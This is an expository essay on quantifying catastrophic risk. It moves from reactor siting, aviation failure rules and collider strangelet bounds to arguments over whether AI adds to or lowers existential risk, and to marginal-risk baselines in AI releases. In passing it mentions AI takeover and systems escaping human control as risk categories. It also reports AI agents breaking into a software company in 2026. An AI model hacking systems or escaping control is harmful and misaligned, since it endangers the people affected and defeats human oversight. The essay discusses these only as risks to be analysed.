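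Listing the sources of risk is especially difficult for a new technology. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes how General Electric, which ran the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington State, tried in 1953 to calculate the chance of a disaster. The company planned to break each possible disaster into a chain of small faults and combine their probabilities. Eight months later it concluded that it could not get realistic results. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both reactors and statistics. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions risk frameworks adapted from nuclear power and aviation, and AI developers who use them may face a similar difficulty.

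The committee that advised on reactor safety at the time had proposed a cruder precaution. It wanted an empty area around each reactor with a radius, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts:

0.01 × √250,000 = 5 miles

The formula protected people without requiring anyone to list the possible accidents. But it was so cautious that the required areas extended beyond Hanford's huge site, and the committee had to look for another solution. A regulator who can't list the hazards may have to choose between a costly precaution and a risk budget that omits some of them.

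### Failures with a shared cause

Nobody can test a single aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers usually reach such small probabilities by combining larger ones. If three separate controls each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an hour of flight, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

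But, as with Hansson's two valves, a fire could destroy all three. If such a fire has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting in that hour, it alone makes the loss of all three controls 10,000 times as likely as the limit allows. A fourth control in the same place wouldn't help, because the fire could destroy it too.

The FAA deals with this by requiring more than the multiplication. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, except in a few cases that are physically implausible or need extremely rare conditions. If engineers can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one failure. Manufacturers must look for shared causes such as leaking fluids, local fires, maintenance mistakes and a sensor that supplies several systems. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, likewise warned that one safe-design technique by itself is "seldom adequate".

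These precautions depend on engineers recognising which failures could be catastrophic. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from one sensor caused flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not classed this malfunction as catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds, so neither the one-in-a-billion limit nor the ban on single failures applied to it. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document their assumptions about pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance includes this instruction.

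The FAA says it is not currently feasible to put probabilities on errors by flight crews, but it still requires manufacturers to consider them. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as enough for approval.

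## Collider disasters compared with natural risks, 1999 to 2004

In 1999 physicists had to judge the possibility that an experiment would destroy the Earth. Unlike regulators of aircraft and reactors, they had no accident records or death rates to start from.

In July 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light to recreate the hot matter that existed just after the Big Bang. That month, Scientific American printed a letter from a reader who asked whether the collisions could make a black hole that would swallow the planet. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed black holes but mentioned another hypothetical object, the strangelet. The Sunday Times soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens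 collider fears* (1999), Brookhaven responded with a press release saying there was "no chance" of a disaster.

The laboratory's director also asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished by the end of September, about two months after the laboratory had announced the answer. Three physicists with ties to CERN, the European laboratory that planned similar experiments, did a separate study.

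### The feared events

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three disasters. The first was the creation of a black hole. They calculated that a RHIC collision would reach at most 10⁻²² on a scale where a black hole forms at 1. The second was that, if empty space is not already in its most stable state, a violent enough disturbance could trigger a change in it that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

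Most attention went to the strangelet. Ordinary matter consists of two kinds of quark, and a strangelet would also contain many of a third kind, the strange quark. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, but a negatively charged one would attract an atomic nucleus, absorb it and perhaps carry on until it had consumed the planet. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN study by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), estimated that this would reduce the Earth to a ball about 100 metres in radius.

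For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last, a collision would have to be able to make one, and its charge would have to be negative. Busza and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. A strangelet is cold compared with the collision, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. By one calculation, even if a typical dangerous strangelet could exist, it would take about 10⁴⁶ collisions to make one. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making one was:

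2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁶ = 2 × 10⁻³⁵

### Natural collisions as a test

Because the theory of strange matter was incomplete, both groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei such as iron, and they have been striking the Moon for billions of years. The physicists treated these collisions as earlier runs of the same experiment. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. This was a much better use of cosmic rays than Libby's, who had used them to argue that people should accept fallout.

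Suppose the Moon has survived N collisions similar to those at RHIC. If the chance of disaster in each were much more than 1/N, the Moon would probably not have survived. The risk from n collisions at RHIC is therefore probably no more than about n/N.

About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon. But a strangelet made there would usually be moving fast and would break up when it hit other nuclei. In RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. To allow for this, the committee divided the number of lunar collisions by a million, leaving 10²². It then divided RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10²², which gave a limit on the risk of 1 in 50 billion.

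RHIC would use gold, however, and at a higher energy than most of these natural collisions. A closer match meant fewer collisions to count and a weaker limit:

| Natural collisions counted | Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold with iron, at lower energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
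| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | No limit |

The committee relied on the first row because theory suggested that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a fair substitute for gold.

Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of fast strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on, like those in RHIC, and a slow strangelet from one would drift until it became part of a new star, which it would consume in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so strangelets can't be destroying many stars. This limited the risk from RHIC to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars slowly, the limit was a hundred times weaker.

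Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", a figure they got by dividing 1 by their upper limit on the yearly risk, 2 × 10⁻⁹. But if the yearly risk were that high, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those 500 million years would be about 63 per cent.

### Multiplying by the world's population

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that nobody had asked how improbable the end of the world must be before an experiment may go ahead. He multiplied the limit from Dar and colleagues by the number of people alive:

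0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

The committee's limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk of a collider disaster allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. The limits in the first version of its report were ten times weaker. Kent quotes the committee as saying that a limit of about 1 in 10,000, which allowed for up to 600,000 expected deaths, still left "a comfortable margin of error".

Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd". His reaction is understandable, since most people ignore a personal risk of 1 in 50 million, roughly an American's annual chance of being killed by a shark. But RHIC would impose the risk on everybody, and as with Sakharov's carbon-14, a risk that is negligible for each person can be serious when billions of people share it.

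A better objection is that expected deaths are only an average, and human extinction can't average out over repeated trials because it can happen only once. Kent answered by imagining that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak. He thought no government would have allowed that, whatever physicists might learn. If a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing a number of people equal to the expected deaths, then a risk equal to the limit was also unacceptable.

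Some people would reject that last step and prefer an experiment that will almost certainly kill nobody to one that will certainly kill 120. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which is a reason to count it as worse than the immediate deaths alone.

### Upper bounds and best estimates

The limits are upper bounds, the highest risks consistent with the evidence, so they don't mean that RHIC could be expected to kill 120 people. Similarly, if a town has recorded no July snow in a century, the records alone can't rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 100, but anyone who knows that the town is in the Sahara will put the chance far lower.

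An upper bound on a risk can be far from an estimate of it, as CERN's planned experiment with lead nuclei showed. The experiment would run at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and collisions that violent are rarer in nature. The method of Dar and colleagues therefore gave an upper bound about 53,000 times weaker than RHIC's, or roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Dar and colleagues said it would be advisable to improve this bound. Yet most of the theories that Busza and colleagues examined implied that strangelets became less likely as energy rose. The bound was higher because there was less evidence, not because anyone had found a new reason to expect a disaster.

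The physicists' best reply to Kent was that they had made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and believed the true risk was far below the resulting bounds. By counting iron as well as gold, and collisions at lower energies, the committee strengthened the supernova bound to about 10⁻²¹. Multiplying that by the world's population gives at most about 0.000000000006 expected deaths.

Kent agreed that the true risk could be zero, and that it was zero if current theory was correct. He objected to treating the pessimistic bounds as sufficient reassurance. Doing so requires being willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the bound, and 1 in 50 million is too high. In 2000, after his criticism, the committee published a revised version that declined to say what limit would be acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent thought this case might be defensible, but the public had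 heard a different one. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

### The asteroid test

Some policymakers at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test" for deciding whether an experiment's risk was acceptable. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might kill everybody. Allowing for the chance that some people would survive, Kent put the natural risk of extinction at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. An experiment passes the test if its risk is below about 1 in a billion a year.

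The bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 in a billion a year, narrowly fails the test. The committee's preferred bound passes easily, but its weakest numerical bound is a thousand times too high. So people who accepted the test would still have had to argue about which collisions to count.

The test has the same flaw as Hansson's comparison between a chemical and lightning, because the collider's risk would add to the risk from asteroids. Kent remarked that although everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for saying that those deaths were few compared with natural ones.

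The asteroid risk can also change. Scientists were already considering ways to deflect asteroids, and if they succeeded, the risk allowed for colliders by comparison would have to shrink. If governments could deflect asteroids cheaply and failed to do so, their inaction would be a mistake and a poor standard for judging other risks.

A more cautious version allows only risks very small compared with the natural risk. At a tenth of one per cent, the share the NRC chose for reactors, the limit would be 1 in a trillion a year, or 0.006 expected deaths a year. This version is easier to defend because it is based on how much risk an experiment adds, but it would still need a rule for dividing the allowance among experiments.

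Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project during the Second World War, reportedly said he would have cancelled the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above 3 in a million. This precedent sets a limit thousands of times looser than the asteroid test. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, believed Compton had made the number up.

### A limit borrowed from nuclear waste

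Kent preferred to start from standards for ordinary hazards. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the yearly risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site reduced below 1 in a million for the people most exposed. He took a typical accident to kill about five people, which gives 0.000005 expected deaths a year. To find the equivalent risk of killing everybody, he divided by the world's population:

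0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Kent's limit on the acceptable risk of destroying the Earth is 1 in a million billion a year. The bound from Dar and colleagues is about two million times higher. Kent then included future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity would otherwise last another billion years, destroying the Earth would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

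The bound from Dar and colleagues fails even a looser standard than Kent's, which arguably came from an unusually strict industry. The NRC's cancer goal would let a nuclear plant with a million neighbours cause two deaths a year. In a population of six billion, an extinction risk of about 3 in 10 billion a year would cause the same expected number of deaths. That is more than 300,000 times Kent's figure, but the bound from Dar and colleagues is six times this looser limit, and a nuclear plant supplies electricity in return for its risk.

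Kent accepted that the benefits of physics might make 10⁻¹⁵ too strict, since a discovery at RHIC could one day save many lives. He was more confident that society should agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in the result. Setting the limit first would prevent either side from choosing an asteroid or a waste dump as the comparison once it knew which answer it wanted.

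### When the argument itself may be wrong

The physicists' reply depends on their theory being right, and a calculation can't include the chance that the whole calculation is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters for very small risks. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

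A safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported one.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument about exploding stars. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 3 in 1,000. Experts do make such errors. In 1954 American bomb designers expected a test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Kent himself misstated one of the committee's bounds by a factor of two and corrected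 it only in 2015.

A flawed argument does not make a disaster likely, however. If the argument about stars failed, the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet would still all have to hold. Suppose that they are independent and that each has a 1 in 100 chance. With a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw, the extra risk is:

0.003 × (1/100)⁴ = 3 × 10⁻¹¹

That comes to about 0.2 expected deaths. If each condition has a 1 in 10 chance instead, the figure is 1,800. Nobody can measure these chances, so the result depends heavily on how much one trusts the theory.

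Extra arguments help most when they don't share weaknesses. The theoretical case and the cosmic-ray evidence support each other to some extent, but Kent pointed out that the cosmic-ray bounds also rely on theory. In a 2008 study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, two physicists gave three successive arguments against a black-hole disaster, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. One of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even three good arguments can hardly justify that much confidence, because the chance that all three are wrong is surely greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

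Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They reason that, with no plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. Strangelets are different because physicists could describe how one might consume the Earth.

RHIC had been running for about five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets have been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the ages of planets and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. The gap turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that when Brookhaven switched RHIC on.

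## The claim that AI is no more dangerous than other existential risks

Asteroids came up again as a benchmark in November 2023, this time for AI. On the 17th the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Bloomberg News reported that arguments over safety had played a part. The next day the economist Tyler Cowen wrote a column about the fear behind those arguments, that AI might kill everyone. Cowen (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Ouster and the AI Safety Debate*, told Bloomberg's readers that AI is "no more dangerous than the many other existential risks facing humanity". His examples were supervolcanoes, stray asteroids and nuclear war. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.)

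Cowen knew that the comparison was an odd way to reassure people, and he apologised to readers who weren't reassured. He was partly answering the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, as Cowen put it, believes that humanity has entered its last hour. The comparison makes sense as a reply to a forecast of almost certain doom, because it puts the risk much lower. But Cowen also wanted to persuade people not to stop or slow AI, and the comparison alone can't do that.

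The full column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, contains two arguments that are easy to confuse because they involve the same dangers. One is that AI joins a list of dangers that humanity already lives with, which serve as precedents. The other is that AI will probably reduce the total danger, because better science would protect people against everything else on the list.

### One more risk among many

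People were still making the first argument in September 2026. In the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz (2026) listed asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and several other ways humanity could end, and called AI "merely the latest". The experts they consulted said the real problem is that people find it hard to put such threats into perspective. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told them, "We tolerate risks that we’re used to but fear the new ones."

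Hammitt is surely right about the psychology. But if people judge familiar risks too leniently and new ones too harshly, they may fear AI too much, or they may have become too comfortable with nuclear weapons.

Under the addition rule, AI's risk adds to the combined risk of everything on Cowen's list, even if AI is no more dangerous than any one item on it. This is a more basic problem for the argument, and it also applied to the asteroid test that policymakers discussed for colliders.

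It is also unclear how big a risk Cowen had in mind, because his three examples differ enormously. Broad and Metz report that NASA puts the chance of an asteroid endangering human existence this century at essentially zero. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets, 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that these figures are meant only to show the right order of magnitude, but his estimate for nuclear war is still a thousand times his estimate for asteroids. If each catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the asteroid figure would mean 8,000 expected deaths and the nuclear figure 8 million. Ord's estimate for AI was 1 in 10, so he would reject the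 comparison with any of the three.

The ranking also depends on how the risks are measured. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 essay by two critics of the debate about AI and extinction, describes a study by RAND, an American research institute, of how AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few warheads to kill everyone, though a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. Nuclear war therefore ranks low by the chance of extinction but much higher by the chance of a billion deaths. Cowen granted that the dangers he named might not kill everyone, but thought they could still deal civilisation a decisive blow.

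Society has also tried to reduce these dangers rather than simply accept them. NASA assesses the threat from asteroids, and governments use treaties and the threat of retaliation to try to prevent nuclear war. Anyone who cites nuclear war as a precedent for AI should probably want a comparable effort to keep AI under control. Cowen did say that people should encourage work on making AI safer.

A comparison can also make a large number sound small. Broad and Metz write that scientists consider the risk of a pandemic wiping out most of humanity to be low, "if not zero", and then give Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. If such a pandemic killed everyone, a 1 in 30 chance of it would amount to about 270 million expected deaths.

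Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, compared the risks more carefully in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the danger at about 1 per cent and called it "a tail risk worth considering", though not the dominant source of risk in the world. Steven Byrnes quotes the phrase in his critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, and treats the 1 per cent as a risk of extinction. The original essay's introduction also covers an AI takeover that would be similarly catastrophic.

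Belrose and Pope used the comparison to rank AI among the world's dangers, which is a reasonable use of it. A government with limited money has to decide which dangers to work on first, so the risks compete for funding. It should still ask how much the money would reduce each danger, since a small risk may be much cheaper to reduce than a large one. But a low ranking doesn't make a risk acceptable. If the 1 per cent were a chance of extinction, it would amount to 80 million expected deaths.

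The two critics in Breakthrough Journal think that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. They observe that the OpenAI agents that broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 often used methods that human hackers have used for decades. This is useful to know because some of the old defences may still work. But it is little evidence of how large the risk is, and it suggests that AI may be making an old danger worse.

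Cowen writes that AI may help terrorists make biological weapons, but that the internet has already made this a major worry. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack was 1 per cent before the internet, is 2 per cent now and would be 4 per cent with AI. AI would then add twice as much risk as the internet did, and the earlier increase wouldn't excuse it.

### Whether AI would lower the total

Cowen's second argument is that AI is "more likely to lower than to raise net existential risks". This argument doesn't depend on precedent. It compares a world with AI to a world without it, which are the two options if the decision is whether to build it. President Kennedy defended nuclear tests the same way, saying that falling behind the Soviet Union would be more dangerous than fallout. Someone who thinks building nuclear weapons was a terrible mistake can still accept Cowen's reasoning, and may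 find it more persuasive, since there is more danger for AI to remove.

The argument does need numbers. Suppose that the background risk, meaning the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation this century, is 20 per cent. Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, and that the two risks are independent. Both figures are invented. If AI does nothing to reduce the other dangers, the total is:

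1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

To break even, AI has to bring the total back down to 20 per cent. Call the new background risk b. Then:

(1 − b) × 0.9 = 0.8, so b = 1 − 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.11

AI would therefore have to cut the background risk by nearly half, from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. Even if it cut the background risk to 15 per cent, preventing a quarter of all other catastrophes, the total risk would still rise to 23.5 per cent.

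The size of the cut depends on how dangerous AI itself is. With the background risk still at an invented 20 per cent:

| AI's own risk | Total risk if AI reduces nothing else | Background risk at which AI breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| 5% | 24% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 28% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 36% | 0% |
| 30% | 44% | Impossible |

If Belrose and Pope's 1 per cent estimate of the risk from AI is right, AI has to reduce other existential risks very little to offset the risk it adds. But if AI is more dangerous than all the other risks combined, it can't offset its own risk, however useful it is, because even eliminating all the others would not be enough.

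Ord's estimates suggest that AI adds more existential risk this century than it could remove. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast episode about his book, gives his total for the century as 1 in 6. He puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 7 per cent for everything else. His figures are rough, and they are for a century with AI in it; the other risks might be greater without AI. Still, someone who shares his general view of the risks can't easily agree with Cowen that AI will lower the total this century.

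The argument also needs evidence that AI would reduce the large risks. Better science might deflect every dangerous asteroid, but that risk is already so small that removing it would hardly change the total. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano, and preventing a nuclear war depends on governments at least as much as on scientists. Pandemics are more promising, and Cowen expects AI to help develop defences and cures, but it could also help someone start one. Broad and Metz report that Anthropic, another AI developer, said in September 2026 that it had foiled several attempts at research that might have led to biological weapons. To count pandemics in AI's favour, one has to show that it will help people who make vaccines more than people who make weapons.

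Cowen admitted that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers total risk. Given that uncertainty, he chose "a world with more intelligence and science rather than less". Scott Alexander's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* had criticised an earlier post of Cowen's for similar reasoning, which moved from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". That criticism isn't quite fair to the column, because Cowen bases his optimism on the argument that science has to be part of any solution to the other dangers. But he also complains that the pessimists have no extensive body of peer-reviewed research behind them, and by his own account his claim about total risk has no better support.

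Cowen also argues that investors who expected a catastrophe would demand more compensation for holding shares, and that they aren't doing so. Pessimists could bet against the market, yet nearly all those he asks say they haven't changed their investments. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen was still making this challenge in September 2026, and Liron Shapira discussed it that autumn in the podcast episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly optimistic, and that "buy Nvidia" had served him well. That advice is consistent with their fears, since someone who expects AI to become powerful before it becomes dangerous has good reason to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips AI runs on.

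Cowen's appeal to market prices is hard to reconcile with his claim that the world without AI is in serious danger. He assumes that investors would have noticed a serious danger, but if calm markets show that AI is unlikely to end civilisation, they show the same about nuclear war and pandemics. The background risk is then small, and AI has little to offset.

### When the background risk is already high

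Under the addition rule, a new risk lowers the chance of survival by less when the background risk is higher, because a new catastrophe can only destroy a world that something else hasn't already destroyed. This may seem to favour Cowen. If the background risk is zero, a 10 per cent risk from AI lowers the chance of survival from 100 to 90 per cent, a loss of 10 percentage points. If the background risk is 20 per cent, survival falls from 80 to 72 per cent, a loss of 8 points. If it is 90 per cent, survival falls from 10 to 9 per cent, a loss of 1 point.

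The effect is slight for smaller risks. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one danger and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another. Making the first danger one point less likely raises the overall chance of survival by 0.99 points, and doing the same for the second raises it by 0.8, so the first improvement is worth about 24 per cent more. The philosopher Adam Elga gave a similar calculation in an online discussion. He agreed that the difference is modest when humanity has a better than 90 per cent chance of surviving each danger, and pointed out that Ord had noted in an appendix to *The Precipice* that it matters little when all the risks are close to zero.

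Even where the effect is large, it does less to excuse a new risk than it may seem to. In each of these cases, AI removes a tenth of humanity's remaining chance of survival. If AI's benefits go only to a civilisation that survives, AI would have to make that civilisation's future at least 11 per cent better to justify a 10 per cent risk, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. The background risk reduces the expected benefits and the expected losses by the same proportion, so it does not change the comparison. The background risk favours AI only if the benefits arrive early enough for people to enjoy them before some other disaster strikes.

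Treating other risks as background also leaves some of the blame unassigned. If two inventions each have an independent 50 per cent chance of destroying the world, each inventor could treat the other's invention as background and claim to lower the chance of survival by only 25 percentage points. But together the inventions lower it by 75 points, so neither inventor accounts for a third of the damage.

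The philosopher David Thorstad examined what pessimism implies over a much longer period in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In a simple model of this kind, humanity faces the same risk r in every century. The expected number of future centuries it survives is then:

(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect to survive 4 more centuries, compared with 99 if it is 1 per cent. A single additional 10 per cent risk from AI removes a tenth of that expected future, which is 40 years in the first case and nearly 1,000 years in the second. Thorstad was challenging the view that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable. If the risk is high and stays high, he argued, preventing one catastrophe achieves much less than people suppose, because another will probably follow before long. By the same reasoning, adding a risk does less harm under those conditions.

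A pessimist can avoid this conclusion by expecting the danger to fall soon and stay low. Ord hopes for such a future, which he calls "existential security", and Cowen could say that AI is the way to reach it. Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation but would otherwise cut the risk from 20 per cent a century to 1 per cent for good. The expected future is then 0.9 × 99, or about 89 centuries, compared with 4 without AI. This argument is far stronger than the one about a single century, but it may be too strong, since on these numbers AI would be worth building even if it had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. It depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI would bring lasting safety, for which nobody has evidence.

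This version of the argument also gives very little reason to oppose a delay. Cowen mentions the calls for a six-month pause in AI development, and thinks it would have been a mistake even to slow down the printing press or electricity. With a background risk of 20 per cent a century, the chance of a catastrophe in any six months is about 0.11 per cent. Even if AI would remove that danger completely from its first day, a pause would reduce the total risk if it lowered AI's own risk from 10 per cent to less than about 9.9 per cent. A pause has other drawbacks, and Cowen worries about China getting ahead. But someone who wants AI for the sake of humanity's survival should be willing to wait six months for a slightly safer version.

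### Why a background risk can make people more cautious

Economists who study risks to wealth have concluded that facing one risk can make people more rather than less cautious about others. Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, considered unfair background risks, which lose money on average. They call a person risk vulnerable if such a risk makes that person more cautious about every other independent risk. For a risk-vulnerable person, an unfair background risk can never make a bad gamble worth taking. Keenan and Snow (2003), in *Locally Greater Vulnerability to Background Risk*, note that fair background risks, which break even on average, have the same effect.

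Suppose that a woman has £100,000, and that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so every doubling is worth the same to her. Someone offers her an even chance of winning £26,000 or losing £20,000. For a person like her, the value of two equally likely outcomes is the square root of their product:

√(126,000 × 80,000) ≈ £100,400

This is a little more than she has, so she takes the gamble. Now suppose that she is also waiting for the result of a lawsuit that will either bring her £50,000 or cost her £50,000, with equal probability. If she refuses the gamble, her position is worth:

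√(50,000 × 150,000) ≈ £86,600

If she accepts, she could end up with £30,000, £76,000, £130,000 or £176,000. The fourth root of the product of these figures is about £85,000, so she should refuse. The gamble is the same as before, but now she might lose both the lawsuit and the bet, and £20,000 matters far more to somebody with only £50,000 left.

Not everybody is risk vulnerable. For example, a background risk would make no difference to somebody who was equally cautious at every level of wealth. Economists measure a person's caution at wealth w by r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), where u is the satisfaction that wealth brings. Gollier and Pratt show that two conditions together are sufficient for risk vulnerability: caution must decrease as wealth rises, and r″ must be at least as large as r′ × r. The woman meets both, because her r is 1/w, which falls as w rises, and her r″ is 2/w³, which is larger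 than r′ × r, or −1/w³. There is plenty of evidence for the first condition, including the laboratory and field studies cited by Bacon, Conte and Moffatt in *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, in which people took more risks as they became richer.

*Proper Risk Aversion* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1987) had earlier proposed a stricter condition, under which one undesirable gamble can never make another, independent one desirable, so the two are also undesirable together. Someone who reasons this way about money can regret a danger they are stuck with and have even more reason to refuse another.

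These results don't apply directly to extinction. The woman can lose both her lawsuit and her bet and suffer both losses, but humanity can die out only once. A high background risk therefore means that a new extinction risk lowers the chance of survival by fewer percentage points, whereas the lawsuit makes the bet less attractive. Gollier and Pratt's result also describes how one person treats her own money, and a government deciding for millions of people may have to consider many other things.

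But many of the disasters on Cowen's list would leave survivors, and the lawsuit is the better model for those disasters. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill many of the engineers and officials whom the survivors would need if an AI system got out of control. A country recovering from a nuclear attack would be in an even worse position to deal with such a system. In these cases, the existing dangers are a reason to be more careful with AI.

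## AI developers that measure their risk against competitors' models

Cowen compared AI with asteroids and nuclear war. AI developers more often compare a new model with the tools people already have, including other companies' models. They want to know its *marginal risk*, which is how much it changes the risk from a stated baseline. The *absolute risk* is the total. Suppose a country's yearly chance of a major biological attack would rise from 2 per cent to 3 per cent once a new model came out. The absolute risk would then be 3 per cent, and the model's marginal risk would be 1 percentage point.

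A developer deciding whether to release a model has to compare the world with it to the world without it, so it usually makes sense to measure marginal risk. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends "human-uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI. Nobody can run a similar experiment to find the total chance of a catastrophe.

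*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks, rather than where it creates a new one, such as an AI system that escapes human control. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

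### Choosing a baseline

A model's marginal risk depends on what the developer compares it with. Suppose that a new model brings the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack to 2 per cent. With invented figures for the earlier risks, the same model could look very different:

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 1% | 1 percentage point |
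| The tools of an earlier year | 1.1% | 0.9 points |
| The developer's last model | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| A competitor's latest model | 1.95% | 0.05 points |

By changing the baseline, the developer can make the marginal risk twenty times smaller, while people still face a 2 per cent risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It describes how to estimate each step of an attack from past incidents and expert opinion, and then how much a language model would change it. But it notes that loss of control has no such baseline. An AI system can't escape in a world without AI, so the baseline risk is zero and the marginal risk equals the absolute risk.

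The comparison is simpler when a new system replaces an old one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, even when nobody can check which gives the right answers. As with the French railway rule GAMAB, the old system's risk goes away when the new one arrives, whereas a competitor's model stays on the market.

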